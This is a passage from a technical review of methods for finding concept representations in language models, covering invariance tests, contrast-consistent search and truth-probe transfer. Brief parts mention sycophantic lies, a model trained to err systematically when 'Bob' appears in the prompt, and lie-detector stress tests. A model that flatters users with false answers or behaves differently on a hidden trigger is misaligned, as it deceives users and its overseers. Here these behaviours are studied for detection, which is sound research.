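A control could separate meaning from size by adding a vector of the same length in a random direction, or in a direction from the nuisance component. Dasgupta and colleagues report no such control in the main text or appendices, though the appendices repeat the comparison on more data. On the 1,400 groups, swapping the invariant component gave divergences of 0.010 to 0.183 in three early layers, while swapping the nuisance component never gave more than 0.010. On 200 short reasoning problems, such as working out which country Maya lives in from "Maya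 lives in Brookfield. Brookfield is in Canada," the divergences were about 0.35 to 0.39 for the invariant component and 0.06 to 0.08 for the nuisance component. These results make the difference more reliable, but how much of it is due to size remains unknown.

The model's next token also depended on the nuisance component, the part that was supposed to be irrelevant to meaning. In the main experiments, swapping this component between paraphrases gave a divergence of 0.118 to 0.149, about three times as much as swapping the invariant component. Wording properly affects the next token, which is a likelier explanation than Dasgupta and colleagues' suggestion that some meaning remains in the nuisance component. A model might well begin its reply to "Which language holds official status in France?" differently from its reply to "Identify the language that serves as the official one in France,"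 even if both replies end up naming French. If remaining meaning were the main reason, donors with another meaning should have disturbed the output more than paraphrases did, but they disturbed it slightly less in all nine models, with divergences of 0.109 to 0.138. The sentences with other meanings mostly keep the original sentence structure, which would explain their smaller effect.

For the same reason, the answer can change even when the divergence at the next token is small. For example, replies about the official language and the national currency of France could both begin with "The".

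### Invariant atoms

Ahtesham and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Atoms*, look for a single set of directions that works for all sentences, rather than a new set for each group. They learn 256 of these directions, which they call atoms, for each of seven models. A combination of at most 32 atoms should express a change of meaning, while a paraphrase should produce little response from any atom.

Let *A* be the matrix with the atoms as columns. For a change of meaning Δ_sc and a paraphrase Δ_sp, training minimises a weighted sum of three averages:

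- the squared error in rebuilding Δ_sc from at most 32 atoms
- the squared response to the paraphrase, ‖*A*ᵀΔ_sp‖²
- the deviation of *A*ᵀ*A* from the identity matrix, which discourages atoms from duplicating each other

In the three-dimensional example, the rebuilding term protects against the problem with direction 3, because including that direction would reduce the average squared error by only 0.09, compared with 9 for direction 1.

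The training data have 1,400 groups with about 24 paraphrases and 21 changes of meaning each, 64,093 sentences in all. Ahtesham and Zhong divide the atoms' squared response to each held-out change of meaning by their average squared response to the paraphrases in its group. This ratio averaged between 1.05 and 2.05 for the learned atoms, depending on the model. It averaged between 0.57 and 0.86 for random directions, so by this measure paraphrasing typically moved the activations more than changing the meaning did. Atoms trained only to rebuild changes of meaning scored between 0.58 and 1.02. They rebuilt the changes more accurately than the full method in every model, which shows that learning a compact description of meaning changes does not make atoms insensitive to wording without the penalty on paraphrases.

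The average ratio was above 1, but the ratio varied widely with the kind of meaning change. In the six models with a breakdown, it was between 1.69 and 4.82 for negation but between 0.49 and 0.68 for replacing one entity with another, such as battery storage with capacitor storage. The atoms thus responded less to a new entity than to a paraphrase, which is the opposite of what the invariance criterion requires. Replacing BOOK with LEMON is also a change of entity, so these atoms would be poor candidates for the concept BOOK.

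Whether a ratio is high depends on how far the dataset's paraphrases depart from the original wording, so it needs to be compared with the ratio for random directions on the same sentences rather than with a fixed standard of 1. On a separate set of 210 sentence pairs with minimal edits, random directions scored 1.32 in one model and 1.54 in another, while the learned atoms scored 1.61 and 1.68.

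Ahtesham and Zhong also found that a small denominator could inflate the ratio. In layer 4 of Google's Gemma-2-9B, the ratio reached 14.03 because the paraphrases produced unusually little response. When they let the atoms change direction from sentence to sentence, the ratio rose as high as 40.57, but the resulting atoms could barely reconstruct a change of meaning. They did not count either result as a success, and chose layers based on reconstruction error and stability as well as the ratio.

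A more limited adjustment, which only rescales each atom depending on the sentence, improved the ratio in all seven models when tested on new rewrites of sentences seen in training. On groups held out of training, however, the adjusted atoms did worse than the shared ones in every model. The adjustment seems to have learned something about particular sentences in addition to anything it learned about meaning.

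### What the matched controls rule out

Unlike the swap test, Ahtesham and Zhong's interventions include controls of the same size. They took 500 pairs of an original sentence and a version with another meaning, and expressed the difference between the two activations in terms of the atoms. They then subtracted the 32 largest contributions from the activation of the changed version and measured how far the output moved towards the model's output for the original. Their score is

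*R* = 1 − KL after the intervention / KL before it,

where both divergences are from the output for the original sentence. A score of 1 means that the output has become the same as the original's, and 0 means no progress.

The median score ranged from 0.074 to 0.290 across models. Adding the contributions to the original activation moved the output towards the changed version by similar amounts. Subtracting a vector of the same length built from other atoms gave scores within 0.01 of zero. Scrambling the sizes and signs of the contributions did the same in all but one model, where the score was −0.013. The effect therefore depends on the direction of the change and not just on its size.

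However, the effect may not depend on the atoms being invariant. The subtracted vector approximates the difference between the two activations, so subtracting it moves one activation partway toward the other. This should bring the outputs closer whichever directions supplied the approximation. The control vectors point in other directions, so subtracting them does not bring the activations closer in this way. A more informative comparison would repeat the intervention with the atoms trained only for reconstruction, which approximate the difference better but respond strongly to paraphrases. If they moved the output just as far, invariance would have contributed nothing to the causal effect. Ahtesham and Zhong do not report this comparison.

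Individual atoms are also only partly reproducible. Ahtesham and Zhong trained each model's atoms five times from the same starting point and paired the most similar atoms between runs. Depending on the model, 24% to 47% of the pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.9. The spaces spanned by the atoms agreed better, with an average similarity of 0.81 to 0.89. Attributing the results to the whole set of atoms is therefore safer than naming a single atom after a concept.

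The measured invariance also depended partly on which model wrote the paraphrases, even within one language and one kind of rewrite. A Mistral model wrote the main dataset, and a Qwen model wrote a second one. Atoms trained on Qwen's rewrites kept only 31% to 68% of their ratio when tested on Mistral's, though the ratio stayed above 1. Atoms trained on Mistral's rewrites scored higher on Qwen's than on Mistral's.

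### Keeping what two languages share

Another way to remove the effects of wording from activations is to use translation. Dumas and colleagues average a model's activations while it translates, and Bogdanov and Huang train an SAE to represent the same problem similarly in different languages. A simpler method is to combine an existing SAE's outputs on a text and its translation.

O'Reilly, Jiménez-Ruiz and Weyde (2025), in *Disentangling concept semantics via multilingual averaging in Sparse Autoencoders*, tried this on ontologies, which are formal catalogues of the concepts in a field. They used ontologies about academic conferences and a reference list of 174 pairs of entries, where each pair represents the same concept in two different ontologies. They turned each entry into a short English text, machine-translated it into French and Chinese, and ran all the versions through Google's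 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model.

They then combined the English version with one translation at a time. They averaged the two values of each unit that was active in both versions and dropped units that were active in only one. Dropping units accounts for most of the filtering. For the entry "Author", the English text activated 11 units and the Chinese text activated 8, with only 3 in common.

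To test the result, O'Reilly and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between entries from different catalogues and correlated it with whether the entries were paired in the reference list. A correlation of 1 would mean that similarity perfectly separated matching pairs from all others.

| Text | English only | English and French | English and Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
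| Longer description | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

Combining languages raised the correlation in all four cases, though barely for the longer descriptions in French. With only 174 matching pairs, the exact values are uncertain. The higher correlations could also reflect shared words. In O'Reilly and colleagues' example of a matching pair, both entries are named "Author", and a translator will usually render the same name the same way. Entries that match in meaning but have different names would be a harder test.

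The procedure checks only half of the invariance criterion, because it keeps any unit that is active in both languages, even one that is active on every text. The three units that survived for "Author" illustrate the risk. Their automatic labels mention the token "Sant", numerical outputs in technical text, and the token "N" in relation to digits, none of which has a clear connection to authorship. Such labels are often incomplete, so the units may respond to more than the labels suggest. O'Reilly and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch but still interpret the surviving units as a purer representation of meaning because of the correlations. They did not patch or ablate the units, so the experiment does not show whether the model uses them when it processes a text about authors.

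## What invariance can identify in principle

These methods treat stability under rewriting as a sign of meaning. The best theoretical support comes from research on images. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) proves that, under certain assumptions, an encoder trained to be invariant to style keeps all the content and discards the style. However, the theorem concerns content as a whole rather than single concepts, and it has no bearing on which features a trained language model uses.

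### A theorem about content and style

Von Kügelgen and colleagues study a common way to train image encoders, which are networks that turn images into vectors. Software makes an altered version of each image, for example by cropping it or changing its colours, and training pushes the encoder to give both versions the same vector. In their model, an image is *x* = *f*(*c*, *s*), where *c* is a list of content variables, *s* is a list of style variables, and *f* is the process that turns them into pixels. The altered version is *x̃* = *f*(*c*, *s̃*), with the same content and a new style. Style may depend on content. The theorem assumes that:

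- *f* is smooth and has a smooth inverse, so an image fully determines its content and style
- all the variables are continuous, and almost every combination of their values is possible
- altering an image leaves its content exactly the same
- every style variable has some chance of changing, and can then take any value in a small range around the old one

The encoder *g* has one output per content variable, each between 0 and 1. Training minimises the average of ‖*g*(*x*) − *g*(*x̃*)‖², minus the entropy of the outputs. The entropy is highest when the outputs are spread evenly over their range. Without the entropy term, an encoder could reach the minimum by giving every image the same vector, so the term serves as the second half of the invariance criterion.

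Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that if a smooth encoder reaches the minimum, it block-identifies the content, meaning that *g*(*x*) = *h*(*c*) for some invertible function *h*. Anyone who knew *h* could recover the content exactly from the encoder's output, and the output contains no information about style beyond what the content reveals.

The proof starts by constructing an ideal encoder that depends only on the content and spreads its outputs evenly. This encoder achieves the best possible value of both terms, so any other encoder at the minimum must also give *x* and *x̃* the same output and spread its outputs evenly. If such an encoder's output depended on a style variable, then, because the functions are smooth, changing that variable would change the output throughout some region. Alterations make such changes with positive probability, so some pairs would get different outputs,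 which contradicts the requirement that they get the same one. The output is therefore a function of the content alone. Earlier work shows that a smooth function that turns the content into evenly spread outputs must be invertible.

In simulations with five content and five style variables, the encoder's output explained at least 98% of the variance in content. It explained at most 7% of the variance in style when all the variables were independent, but 80% when style depended on content. In the dependent case, knowing the content helps to predict the style, so the result is consistent with the theorem. Similarly, if most legal texts are formal, a probe could read formality from a perfectly invariant feature for law.

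The results were less clear-cut for rendered images of seven kinds of object. Cropping doesn't change the kind of object shown, so the encoder should have kept that information. But when the encoder was trained with large crops alone, a classifier recovered the kind of object from its output with a score of only 0.28, compared with about 0.14 for guessing. The encoder had mostly kept the colours of the object and background, which cropping also leaves unchanged. When training also altered the colours, the score rose to 0.97.

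### From a block of content to one concept

Text violates several of the assumptions. An ambiguous word such as "livre" can leave the content of a text undetermined. The proof relies on small continuous changes, but words are discrete. Paraphrases sometimes alter the meaning, and any names they keep would count as content. Von Kügelgen and colleagues note that in their setting, too, the choice of alterations determines what is content. The encoder also needs the right number of outputs, which nobody knows for a language model. In the simulations, an encoder with too few outputs learned a mixture of the content variables, and one with too many used the spare outputs for style.

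A more basic problem is that the theorem is about encoders trained for invariance, whereas language models are trained to predict the next token, which depends on wording as well as meaning. The theorem might justify training a separate encoder on rewrites, but it doesn't show that a stable feature inside a language model affects the output.

Even if all the assumptions held, *h* could mix concepts. Suppose *c*₁ measures how much a text is about books and *c*₂ how much it is about trade. An encoder that outputs *c*₁ + *c*₂ and *c*₁ − *c*₂ block-identifies the content, but neither output measures either concept alone.

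A small example shows how far invariance narrows the choice. Suppose texts differ only in whether they are about a book (*a*), whether they are about something for sale (*b*), and whether they are in French or English (*s*). There are 2³ = 8 kinds of text. A binary feature assigns 0 or 1 to each kind, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible features. If a feature is invariant under translation, it has one value for each of the four combinations of *a* and *b*, which leaves 2⁴ = 16 features. Two of these are constant, so 14 pass both halves of the criterion:

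| Remaining features | Number |
|---|---|
| *a*, *b* and their negations | 4 |
| "exactly one of *a* and *b*" and its negation | 2 |
| active for only one combination of *a* and *b* | 4 |
| active for all but one combination | 4 |

Requiring invariance and ruling out constants leaves 14 of the 256 candidates, but only *a* and its negation separate texts about books from all others. With a third content bit, 254 candidates would remain. Choosing two features that together preserve all the content doesn't solve the problem either, because each feature stands for *a* or *b* alone in only 8 of the 24 ordered pairs that do this.

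Adding more languages would not rule out any of the 14 features, because they all already ignore the form of the text. Comparing texts that differ in meaning would rule some out. If the feature must change whenever *a* changes and *b* doesn't, four candidates remain: *a*, "exactly one of *a* and *b*", and their negations. If it must also stay the same when only *b* changes, just *a* and its negation remain. But a researcher can only make these comparisons by knowing which texts are about books, so the final choice depends on labels for the concept, not on invariance.

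### Invariant but unused, used but not invariant

A model may not use a feature even if the feature represents the right concept. Consider a toy network with two numbers, *h*₁ and *h*₂, in its middle layer. The first layer sets both to 1 if a text is about a book and to 0 otherwise, whatever the language or format. The last layer reads only *h*₁ to compute the score for the answer "book". The feature *h*₂ is perfectly invariant and decodable, but setting it to zero never changes the output. Since *h*₁ and *h*₂ are equal on every text, no test based only on reading activations can show which one the network uses. Opiełka and colleagues' concept vectors come from heads that barely overlap with those driving the task, which suggests that real models contain something similar.

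A different toy network has a separate feature for each format. The first, *h*₁, is 1 only for open questions about a book, and raises the score for "book". The second, *h*₂, is 1 only for multiple-choice questions whose answer is the book, and raises the score for "b". Removing either feature breaks the answers in one format, so the network uses both. But neither is invariant, because changing the format turns one off and the other on. Invariance is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for a network to use a feature.

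A swap test could also give a misleading result on this network. The sum *h*₁ + *h*₂ is 1 for book questions in either format and 0 for other questions, so it is an invariant feature, and the eigenvalue method would find it if the rewrites included changes of format, but no output uses it. Suppose a researcher takes an open question about a book, where (*h*₁, *h*₂) = (1, 0), and replaces its component along the direction (1, 1) with the component from a question about a lemon, where both are 0. The result is (½, −½), which halves the score for "book". The swap changes the output because the direction (1, 1) overlaps with *h*₁, even though the network has no BOOK feature that it uses in both formats.

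### Looking for truth through negation

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find one concept, truth, by requiring a similar kind of consistency. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. They argue that few other features of a language model have this kind of consistency, so a search for it should find truth without any labels.

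The researcher turns each yes-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", into two texts. One, *x*⁺, ends with "Yes" and the other, *x*⁻, with "No". After running both through the model, the researcher subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and likewise for the "No" texts. This stops the last word itself from separating the two groups. A linear probe *p* then assigns each text a probability of being true, and training minimises the average over all questions of

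[*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]² + min{*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻)}².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. On its own it would allow a probe that always gives 0.5, so the second term favors confidence by pushing one of the probabilities toward zero. If a probe gives "Yes" 0.9 and "No" 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The method then averages *p*(*x*⁺) and 1 − *p*(*x*⁻), which gives 0.85 here, so it answers "Yes". The loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities and kept the better one.

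Across ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. The models' own answers averaged 67.2% after an adjustment for bias towards one answer, and probes trained on the correct labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions in front of the prompt, hoping to separate the model's knowledge from its answers. In one model, this lowered the accuracy of the model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. However, correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the model's answers, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop.

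### Any binary feature can reach zero loss

In Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, the first theorem removes the argument that consistency alone singles out truth. Let *h* be any function that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, for instance 1 if the question contains the letter "m". Define a probe by *p*(*x*⁺) = *h* and *p*(*x*⁻) = 1 − *h*. The first term of the loss is then

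[*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]² = [*h* − *h*]² = 0.

The second is min{*h*, 1 − *h*}², which is also 0 because one of *h* and 1 − *h* is always 0. The loss cannot be negative, so no probe, including one for truth, can have a lower loss. The probe's final prediction is ½[*h* + (1 − (1 − *h*))] = *h*, so it classifies questions by whether they contain an "m". With 100 questions, there are 2¹⁰⁰ classifiers with zero loss.

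Real probes produce probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, so they can only approach zero loss. A second theorem covers them. Given any probe and any target classifier, we can replace both of the probe's probabilities by 1 minus their value wherever the two disagree about a question. The new probe agrees with the target everywhere. In the example with 0.9 and 0.2, the new values are 0.1 and 0.8, and the first term is still 0.01. The second term falls from 0.04 to 0.01, but only because the original loss rewards probabilities near 0 and not those near 1. Farquhar and colleagues correct this asymmetry, and under the corrected loss the old and new probes have exactly the same total loss.

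These results concern which probes exist. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a linear probe may be unable to express an arbitrary classifier, and that training may not find that classifier.

### What the probes found instead

To see which features training finds, Farquhar and colleagues added distracting features to the prompts. In one experiment, the model judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, and each prompt ended with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. The probes for the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla then classified the reviews no better than chance, and many CCS probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. Two simpler unsupervised methods, clustering and principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction of greatest variance, also separated the prompts by the random word. A probe trained on correct labels could still classify the reviews,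 so the activations did contain information about whether they were positive or negative.

A more realistic version inserted the opinion of a character called Alice, who "thinks it is positive" or "thinks it is negative" at random. The unsupervised probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the sentiment of the review. They may have learned only whether Alice's word matched the word at the end of the prompt. In a model trained to follow instructions, the effect became clear only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion several times.

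In another experiment, the task was to identify the topic of a text, and Alice was described as an anti-capitalist who avoids the answer "company". Nearly half the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for texts about companies, but they did well on other topics. The other two methods mostly gave the right answer.

Ordinary differences in the prompt also affected the probes, which were more accurate on questions about common misconceptions when the prompt asked for a literal reading and careful research. A feature that represents what the model knows shouldn't depend on such an instruction, although the instruction could also change how the model processes the question.

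### Whether linearity and salience narrow the choice

A defender of CCS could reply that real probes aren't drawn from all 2¹⁰⁰ classifiers, because they are linear and training favours salient features, meaning directions along which the activations vary a lot. Burns and colleagues found evidence that truth is salient. PCA on the differences between the activations for the two texts in each pair reached 70.1% accuracy, almost as high as CCS, and CCS could sometimes do well after training on a single pair.

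Linearity seems at first to exclude the "Banana" probe. Both texts in a pair contain the same random word, so a probe that only detected "Banana" would give them equal probabilities and have a high loss. The probe in the theorem instead gives 1 to texts with "Banana" and "positive" or with "Shed" and "negative", and 0 to the other two combinations. Its output depends on whether the word and the label match, which a linear probe cannot compute from separate directions for the two.

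The linear probes in the experiment found "Banana" anyway. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* that this happened because the model already has a direction for the combination, and they cite evidence that language models represent such combinations of features. If so, requiring a feature to be linear excludes much less than one would expect. The feature "exactly one of *a* and *b*" in the counting example could also have its own direction in a real model.

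Laurito and colleagues also explain why CCS favours salient features. Let *X* and *Y* be the values of the "Yes" and "No" activations along some direction, after subtracting the averages. The variance of their difference is then

Var(*X* − *Y*) = E(*X*²) + E(*Y*²) − 2E(*XY*),

where E is the average over questions. The first two terms are large when the values are far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last contributes most when *X* and *Y* have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. A direction with high variance therefore tends to have a low CCS loss. This fits Farquhar and colleagues' finding that CCS and PCA agreed on more questions than their accuracies would predict.

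If salience causes the failures, removing the distractor should help. Laurito and colleagues grouped pairs with similar activations and subtracted the averages within each group, which can remove the effect of "Banana" and "Shed" without anyone identifying those words. In the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B, this raised the accuracy of CCS from 0.53 to 0.77 with random words and from 0.56 to 0.77 with Alice's explicit opinion. The method made no difference to the effect of prompt wording. Laurito and colleagues generally found weaker distraction than Farquhar and colleagues, and could not replicate the anti-capitalist experiment in three other models.

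So salience narrows the choice to the most prominent feature, which may not be truth. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested this with a wider range of methods, including probes trained on easy labelled questions. The task was to tell correct from incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. When the prompt reported that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by over 10 percentage points. Adding punctuation mostly changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the character's agreement is the most salient of the three features.

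Another test used political statements labeled separately for accuracy and political leaning. All the methods mostly followed leaning when the prompt was about leaning, and nearly all of them still followed it more closely than accuracy when the prompt was about accuracy.

Later methods add requirements. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues look for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. On standard tests of common misconceptions and mathematics, their method is competitive with training on human labels. Canavan and colleagues tested a method in which the model repeatedly labels examples using its own earlier labels, which produces labels of similar accuracy with less compute. This method was less affected than the others by a distracting feature in a set of online comments, but on the political statements its labels also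 tracked political leaning rather than accuracy.

### From negation to rewrites

With little change, the first theorem also applies to rewrites. Suppose a researcher has 100 statements in five wordings each and looks for a confident binary feature that has the same value for all wordings of a statement. Any assignment of 0 or 1 to the statements meets this requirement if each wording takes its statement's value. The requirement reduces the number of possible labellings from 2⁵⁰⁰ to 2¹⁰⁰, but gives no reason to prefer any of the remaining ones. Requiring negations to have the opposite value would determine the negations' values but still allow all 2¹⁰⁰ assignments.

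More logical requirements would exclude assignments that contradict themselves, but probably not those that match what other people believe. Herrmann and Levinstein raise this objection to coherence as a test of belief. Farquhar and colleagues expect language models to represent what various characters and political groups believe, since this helps to predict text.

The experimental results carry over less directly, because rewrites and negation leave different distractors in place. The two texts of a CCS pair differ only in their last word. Translation replaces most of the wording, so it would rule out a feature for the token "Banana", though not one for the concept BANANA. A faithful translation also preserves Alice's opinion and the political leaning of a statement, because both are part of what the text says.

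CCS was meant to find truth, so it failed when it found Alice's opinion. But a feature for Alice's opinion would be a success for someone who wants to know whether a feature stands for any concept at all. Someone looking for a specific concept such as BOOK can usually label the texts, and probes trained on correct labels worked well throughout Farquhar and colleagues' experiments.

The research group EleutherAI combined the two requirements in a method called VINC-S, which looks for a direction with high variance, opposite values for negations, similar values for paraphrases and, optionally, agreement with some labelled examples. The test used models trained to answer truthfully when "Alice" appears in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" does. EleutherAI trained probes on easy questions with Alice and tested them on hard ones with Bob, measuring how often a probe scored a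 true statement above a false one. Averaged over all layers in one set-up, the best combinations reached 0.648, compared with 0.611 for variance and negation alone and 0.63 for labels alone. The negation requirement lowered the scores, and none of the best combinations included it. EleutherAI concluded that paraphrase invariance "might be slightly useful" and thought it worth testing again in more capable models.

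## Reading a concept with probes across rewrites

Once a probe can read a concept such as truth from a model's activations, a researcher can apply it unchanged to activations from rewritten text, or train a new probe on those activations. If the original probe fails, the direction it learned doesn't carry the concept in the new form, but another direction may. If a new probe also fails, the concept is probably no longer readable at that layer and position, at least with that kind of probe and that amount of training data.

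Researchers usually score such probes by AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. A value near 0 means the probe separates the two groups well but ranks false statements above true ones.

### The same concept along another direction

*Fair Fact-Checking* (Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026) uses an imaginary model with three-dimensional activations to show how the two tests can disagree. In English, two true claims sit at (2, 1, 0) and (2, −1, 0) and two false ones at (−2, 1, 0) and (−2, −1, 0), so the first coordinate separates them. In Arabic, the true claims sit at (4, 7, 0) and (6, 7, 0) and the false ones at (4, 3, 0) and (6, 3, 0). A probe trained on the English claims reads the first coordinate, which in Arabic is 4 or 6 whether the claim is true or false. A new probe trained on the Arabic claims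 would use the second coordinate and separate them perfectly.

Truth is an equivariant feature in this example. Subtracting the Arabic average, (5, 5, 0), and rotating the result by 90 degrees moves every Arabic claim to the position of its English version. For instance, the claim at (4, 7, 0) moves to (−1, 2, 0) and then to (2, 1, 0).

Something similar seems to happen in real models. Ahmad and colleagues gave eight models 1,500 claims in eight languages and trained a separate probe for each language. In Arabic, the verdicts of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters had an AUC of 0.523, hardly better than guessing, while the probe reached 0.871. When they shifted and rotated the Arabic activations towards the English ones at up to three layers, the verdicts improved to 0.841. The rotation preserves all distances, and they calculated it from pairs of translated claims without truth labels,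 although they used labels to choose the layers. The rotation is therefore unlikely to have supplied the answers, and most of the information must already have been in the Arabic activations, in a form that the later layers barely used.

### What transfer depends on

How well a trained probe works on new text depends partly on the layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports probes that were nearly perfect on simple factual statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated versions, the same probes had an AUC of about 0 in layers 4 to 10 but worked well in the middle layers. Someone who tested only layer 6 would wrongly conclude that the model has no truth direction that works for both.

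Transfer also depends on how different the texts are. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026), which covers grammar in 17 languages, found worse transfer between languages that differ more in structure, with a correlation of −0.66. The probes were at chance in four of the five most distant languages, so they had learned nothing there that could transfer. Without those four, the correlation was weaker, at −0.47, but still significant.

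Successful transfer also needs a check, because the old and new texts may share clues in their wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trains a classifier on the words alone, without activations, and tests it on the new texts in the same way as the probe. The probes that Marks and Tegmark published in 2023 mostly do better than this classifier. After training on number comparisons, the probes for two models scored 0.97 on statements about Spanish translations, while the word classifier scored 0.49.

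Transfer from "larger than" to "smaller than" statements was harder. The word classifier scored 0.00, probably because a high first number makes a "larger than" statement likely to be true and a "smaller than" statement likely to be false. The probe from the 13-billion-parameter model scored only 0.07, so it may have been detecting the size of the first number rather than truth. The probe from the 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.55.

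A shared direction may exist even when an existing probe fails on new data. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of truth, including definitions, empirical facts and facts about fictional worlds. These probes transferred well to each other but scored close to chance, at about 0.55, on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user. A single probe trained on all the kinds of data together worked well on all of them. The narrower probes had failed because a less general direction was enough to fit their training data. For rewrites, this suggests training one probe on several languages or formats together before concluding that they share no direction.

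### Truth in unfamiliar text

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, ran true and false statements from four datasets through ten models from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families. They changed the statements by adding typos or stray punctuation, machine-translating them into French and Spanish, negating them, or reordering the words to resemble Yoda's speech in *Star Wars* ("Much to learn, you still have"). For each changed version of a dataset, they trained and tested a new linear probe and a new small neural network on the activations at the last token.

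They also used P(True), a method that relies on the model's output. They showed the model six examples, asked it whether the statement was correct, and compared the probabilities of the two possible answers.

Haller and colleagues measured how unfamiliar a text is to a model by its perplexity, which is high when the model gives the actual tokens low probabilities. If the model gives each of those tokens a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10. They plotted AUC against the average perplexity of each version of a dataset and fitted a straight line. A more negative slope means AUC falls faster as the text becomes less familiar.

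The simplest dataset, True-False, contains plain statements about subjects such as cities and animals. On its original statements, all three methods had an AUC of at least 0.96 in Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, OpenBookQA elementary science, and MMLU exam questions in many subjects. The slopes for this model were negative in every case:

| Method | True-False | TruthfulQA | OpenBookQA | MMLU |
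|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | −0.46 | −0.42 | −0.87 | −1.89 |
| Neural network | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.77 | −1.76 |
| P(True) | −0.64 | −1.25 | −0.78 | −1.95 |

Among the other models, the neural network's slope on True-False ranged from −0.07 for the smaller Gemma model to −1.53 for Llama 3.1 70B. On MMLU, its slopes for both Gemma models were slightly positive but within about one standard error of zero. The linear probe's slopes for the Gemma models were 0.00 on most of the datasets, often with a standard error of 0.00. This looks more like a probe that never worked than a perfectly stable one. Haller and colleagues left the smallest Llama model out of their comparison of sizes for a similar reason. Its AUC on the original statements was only 0.59, so it had little room to fall.

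Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' representations of truth depend on a superficial resemblance to the training data. Using new probes makes this more plausible than using old ones would, since new probes can find a direction that has moved. But Haller and colleagues chose the layer that was best for the original statements and kept it for all the rewrites, so information that had moved to another layer would count as lost. In Llama 3.1 70B, the slope on True-False was much flatter for P(True), at −0.37, than for the linear probe (−0.98) or the neural network (−1.53). If the model can still judge a statement when asked, some of the information must have survived. The comparison is not exact, because P(True) adds examples and a direct question to the prompt.

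Negation hardly changed the AUC of new probes trained on the negated statements. Haller and colleagues infer that the representations are robust to negation and that earlier failures came from the trained probes. However, they negated every statement. If the "not" has no effect on a model's representations, as it had none on the truth direction in *Represented but misread*, negating every statement only swaps the labels "true" and "false", and a new probe can reverse its sign and score as well as before. A probe trained on a mixture of plain and negated statements would be a better test.

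### Whether perplexity explains the fall

The fall in AUC may reflect the perplexity of the rewritten text more than how the model represents meaning. A punctuation mark after every five characters could prevent the model from recognising the words. The lower AUC would then reflect a failure to understand the text, and the model could still have a truth feature that is stable across all the texts it does understand.

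Alternatively, the original probes may partly measure probability instead of truth. Models usually assign higher probability to true statements than to false ones, and typos could obscure this difference. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) separates probability from truth by adding text before a question to make the wrong answer more likely than the right one. A probe for truth should still rank the right answer higher. Haller and colleagues do not include such a test.

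In their translation results, AUC fell without a measurable rise in perplexity, which suggests that perplexity isn't the whole explanation. But perplexity is an average per token, and models split French and English into tokens differently, so equal perplexity doesn't mean that two texts are equally familiar. Machine translation errors could also have changed whether some statements were true.

Differences between subjects are not simply related to familiarity either. In Llama 3.1 8B, questions on electrical engineering had about three times the perplexity of questions on US history, yet their slope was much flatter (−0.20 against −1.80). This comparison is rough because the engineering probe started at an AUC of only 0.64 and the history questions are over ten times as long.

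For one OLMo model, Haller and colleagues replaced perplexity with a count of how often six-token sequences from the statements occur in a public collection of training data. AUC again fell as the text became rarer. This supports perplexity as a measure of familiarity but doesn't separate familiarity from damage, because a typo makes a text both rarer and harder to read. Natural paraphrases that are equally clear but not equally common would separate the two, but Haller and colleagues say they are hard to produce automatically.

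### A near-perfect probe that failed on paraphrases

Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, tested a previously trained probe on paraphrases. Zolfaghari fine-tuned two versions (trained them further on a small dataset) of each of five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters, one on correct answers and the other on plausible but incorrect ones. On TruthfulQA, a linear probe distinguished the activations of the two versions with an AUC of at least 0.9997 in every model.

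Zolfaghari then paraphrased 106 held-out questions by replacing words, changing the sentence structure, or translating them into another language and back. The AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 for every model and all three kinds of paraphrase. Zolfaghari concludes that the direction is tied to the wording of the questions.

Another of Zolfaghari's results is hard to reconcile with this. Probes trained on TruthfulQA still reached an AUC above 0.99 on MMLU in four of the models and 0.91 in the smallest. MMLU questions share much less wording with the training questions than paraphrases do, so a direction tied to wording should have failed there too. The results may conflict because the fine-tuned models in the paraphrase test may have had different settings from those in the main experiment. Zolfaghari attributes this possible difference to the loss of the original computing environment.

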